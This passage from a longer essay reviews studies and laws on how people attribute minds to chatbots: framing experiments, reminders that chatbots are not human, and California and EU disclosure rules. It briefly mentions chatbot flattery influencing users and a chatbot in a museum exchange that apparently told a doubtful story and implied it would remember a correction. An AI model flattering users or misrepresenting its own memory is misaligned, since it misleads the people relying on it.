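The last column suggests experiments, because if attributing a mind to a chatbot makes people rely on it, changing that attribution should change how much they rely on it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* reports two studies by Allison Chen and colleagues that come close to testing this.

In November 2024, researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialised knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. All three videos were less than five minutes long and had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator. They differed in one section, which the researchers based on Dennett's three stances. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as possible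 companions with their own intentions.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning rose from 4.47 to 5.00, and ratings of emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15. Ratings of physical capacities such as feeling tired did not change. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were doing more than repeating what they had heard.

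The machine video did not lower these ratings below those of people who watched nothing. Seeing more of a mind in LLMs also did not lead people to trust them more. People who watched the companion video trusted LLMs' output less (4.31) than those who watched the tool video (4.77).

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with two options each. Before answering each question, they read an answer from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government has completely banned diving there, and then that tour companies take divers there.

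The companion video again led people to attribute more of a mind to LLMs, but it did not noticeably change how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machines | 75.1% |
| Tools | 74.4% |
| Companions | 76.6% |

The machine video did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, agreement was 85% for consistent answers and 62% for inconsistent ones, a drop of 23 points. Among those who had watched the machine video, it was 87% and 57%, a drop of 30 points.

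Chen and colleagues suggest that the machine video helped people stay vigilant. That would be useful in ordinary life, where a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer. But in the experiment, half the inconsistent answers were right, so rejecting them more often could not be expected to improve scores. Across all groups, participants got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta had contradicted itself.

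### What this does to the link with behaviour

The companion video changed attributions but not overall reliance, and the machine video changed reliance on inconsistent answers without lowering attributions. These results are some evidence against the claim that people rely on a chatbot because they attribute a mind to it. The machine video, at least, probably affected reliance in some other way, perhaps by giving people a reason to expect contradictions and look out for them.

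But the result for the companion video is weaker evidence against a link than it seems. In an exploratory analysis, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement (a coefficient of 0.163). Attributions of emotion showed no such link, which matches what Colombatto and colleagues found. Even if the correlation with cognitive ratings were entirely causal, the companion video would be expected to raise agreement only from 75.8% to about 77.3%, because it had raised those ratings by only about half a point in the first study.

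An effect of 1.5 percentage points is far too small for this experiment to detect, because each group's figure was uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. A more powerful test would have to change people's beliefs about a chatbot's intelligence much more than a short video did.

Such a study would also have to cover memory, sincerity and goals, where folk psychology makes its most distinctive predictions. Theta had no chance to promise anything or take anyone's side. Chen and colleagues point out that their questions were low-stakes and asked in a single short session, and that the videos might have different effects when people want medical advice or emotional support. The participants also used LLMs no more than once or twice a week, so regular users might react differently.

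The second study gives some support to the idea that people use folk psychology by default. People who had watched the companion video rated LLMs' cognitive capacities lower if they had already answered the questions with Theta's help (5.41, compared with 5.83). The same happened after the tool video. A few minutes with a system that kept contradicting itself seems to have partly outweighed the video's message. But ratings did not clearly change across all four groups combined, and real chatbots contradict themselves much less often.

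### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users that they are not human. The reminders are meant to make people less attached by having them remember that the chatbot cannot feel anything. Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, challenged this reasoning in an opinion article in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument.

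One objection to reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot is that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. People confide in a chatbot partly because it will not judge them or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human can hurt them. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't a person. Telling a lonely user that their only source of support is not human may make them lonelier. In extreme cases, they fear a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message.

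The first point has good support, since studies of these relationships show that users know they are talking to a machine. The warnings about harm are inferences from other research. A wish in one person's final message does not show that a reminder caused or would have worsened it. UW-Milwaukee reports that the two researchers want more studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want to find the best wording. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and less risky in less emotional conversations.

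Their argument also matters for the causal claim. If a user knows that her companion is software and still expects it to miss her, her error does not come from mistaking it for a human, and a reminder that it is software corrects a belief she does not hold. Macrine's prediction that people react to human cues regardless of what they believe would explain why reminders fail, and so would the view that users are knowingly engaging with a fictional character.

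Accuracy warnings may have a similar problem. On a University of Oxford blog, Reinecke doubts that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect users from anthropomorphism. People make mistakes too, so a user can accept the warning and still treat the chatbot as a fallible friend.

### Education and less human-like design

The machine video is a small example of AI education, and its results suggest that teaching people how LLMs work can affect what they do without changing how much of a mind they think LLMs have. That may be enough, since a user who knows why a chatbot invents links can check them even if she still thinks of it as clever and kind.

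Surveys are less encouraging, but they can't show what teaching does. Mishra reports that graduates and frequent users were more likely to know that AI systems learn from huge amounts of text, but regular users were no better than others at saying what happens when a chatbot answers a question. In Kang and Yun's study, people who knew more about LLMs even tended to attribute more consciousness to them. To measure the effect of teaching, researchers would need to teach some people and not others, wait a few weeks, and test both groups' predictions about a chatbot they use.

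The experiments give little reason to expect that making chatbots less human-like would greatly reduce users' errors, though it would be the obvious remedy if human cues caused them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot seem clearly more human without changing trust, and Cohn and colleagues found no general effect of the word "I". *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT* (2025) found no significant correlation among university students between seeing ChatGPT as human-like and trusting it. These results mostly concern trust, so they leave open whether a less human-like design would stop people from expecting a chatbot to remember a correction or keep a promise.

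In a more favourable result, Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" AI led more people to the best division of work than the human-like version did. A plain presentation may therefore help most when users must work out for themselves what a system is good at.

Designers can also give users better information without making the chatbot less human. For example, a chatbot can say "I am not sure," as a person would, and Steyvers and colleagues found that this phrase helps when the model's confidence is low.

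### What the law requires

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to give a clear notice that a chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking that it is. In its guide *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law firm Skadden notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to give the notice anyway.

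The rules are stricter for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to an AI. In a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. For all users, the operator must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People who are harmed because an operator broke the law can sue the operator.

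SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes some chatbots, including those that companies use only for customer service. California has since gone further for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions.

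The European Union's rule is broader. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm CMS notes an exception when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The European Commission reads the exception narrowly, according to William Fry, another law firm.

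Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but will influence how authorities enforce the rule. The notice should appear by the first interaction, for example as a plain message at the start or a permanent badge beside the text box. Calling the system an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a sentence in the terms and conditions. An AI agent that acts on its own should also disclose whom it is acting for. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

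### Whether disclosure works

In *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the European Commission says the rules will help people recognise AI and reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The evidence supports this best where people would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot was nearly twice as persuasive when people believed it was human, so labelling it as AI would have removed part of its influence. In their experiment the influence happened to be good, because the chatbot was arguing against conspiracy theories. People also have an interest in knowing whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, however that knowledge affects them.

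Even in these cases, a label may not protect people, since it made no difference to persuasion in Boissin and colleagues' study or to the influence of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' study.

Disclosure has much less support as a remedy for errors about a chatbot when users already know it is one. The woman in the museum exchange knew this, and a badge saying "AI" would not have helped her work out whether the product would save her correction, whether the story about the other museum was true, or whether the chatbot would check next time. A lonely user who gets a reminder every three hours also learns nothing new from it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concerns about harm remain untested.

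A more specific notice might work better than a plain "AI" label. When a chatbot promises to remember something, the app could show whether memory is on and what has been saved. The Commission's guidance that agents should disclose whom they act for is a step in this direction, because users would learn something about the operator's goals that they could not learn from the persona. Researchers could compare such notices with the plain label by asking users to predict what the chatbot will do next and checking their predictions against what it does.
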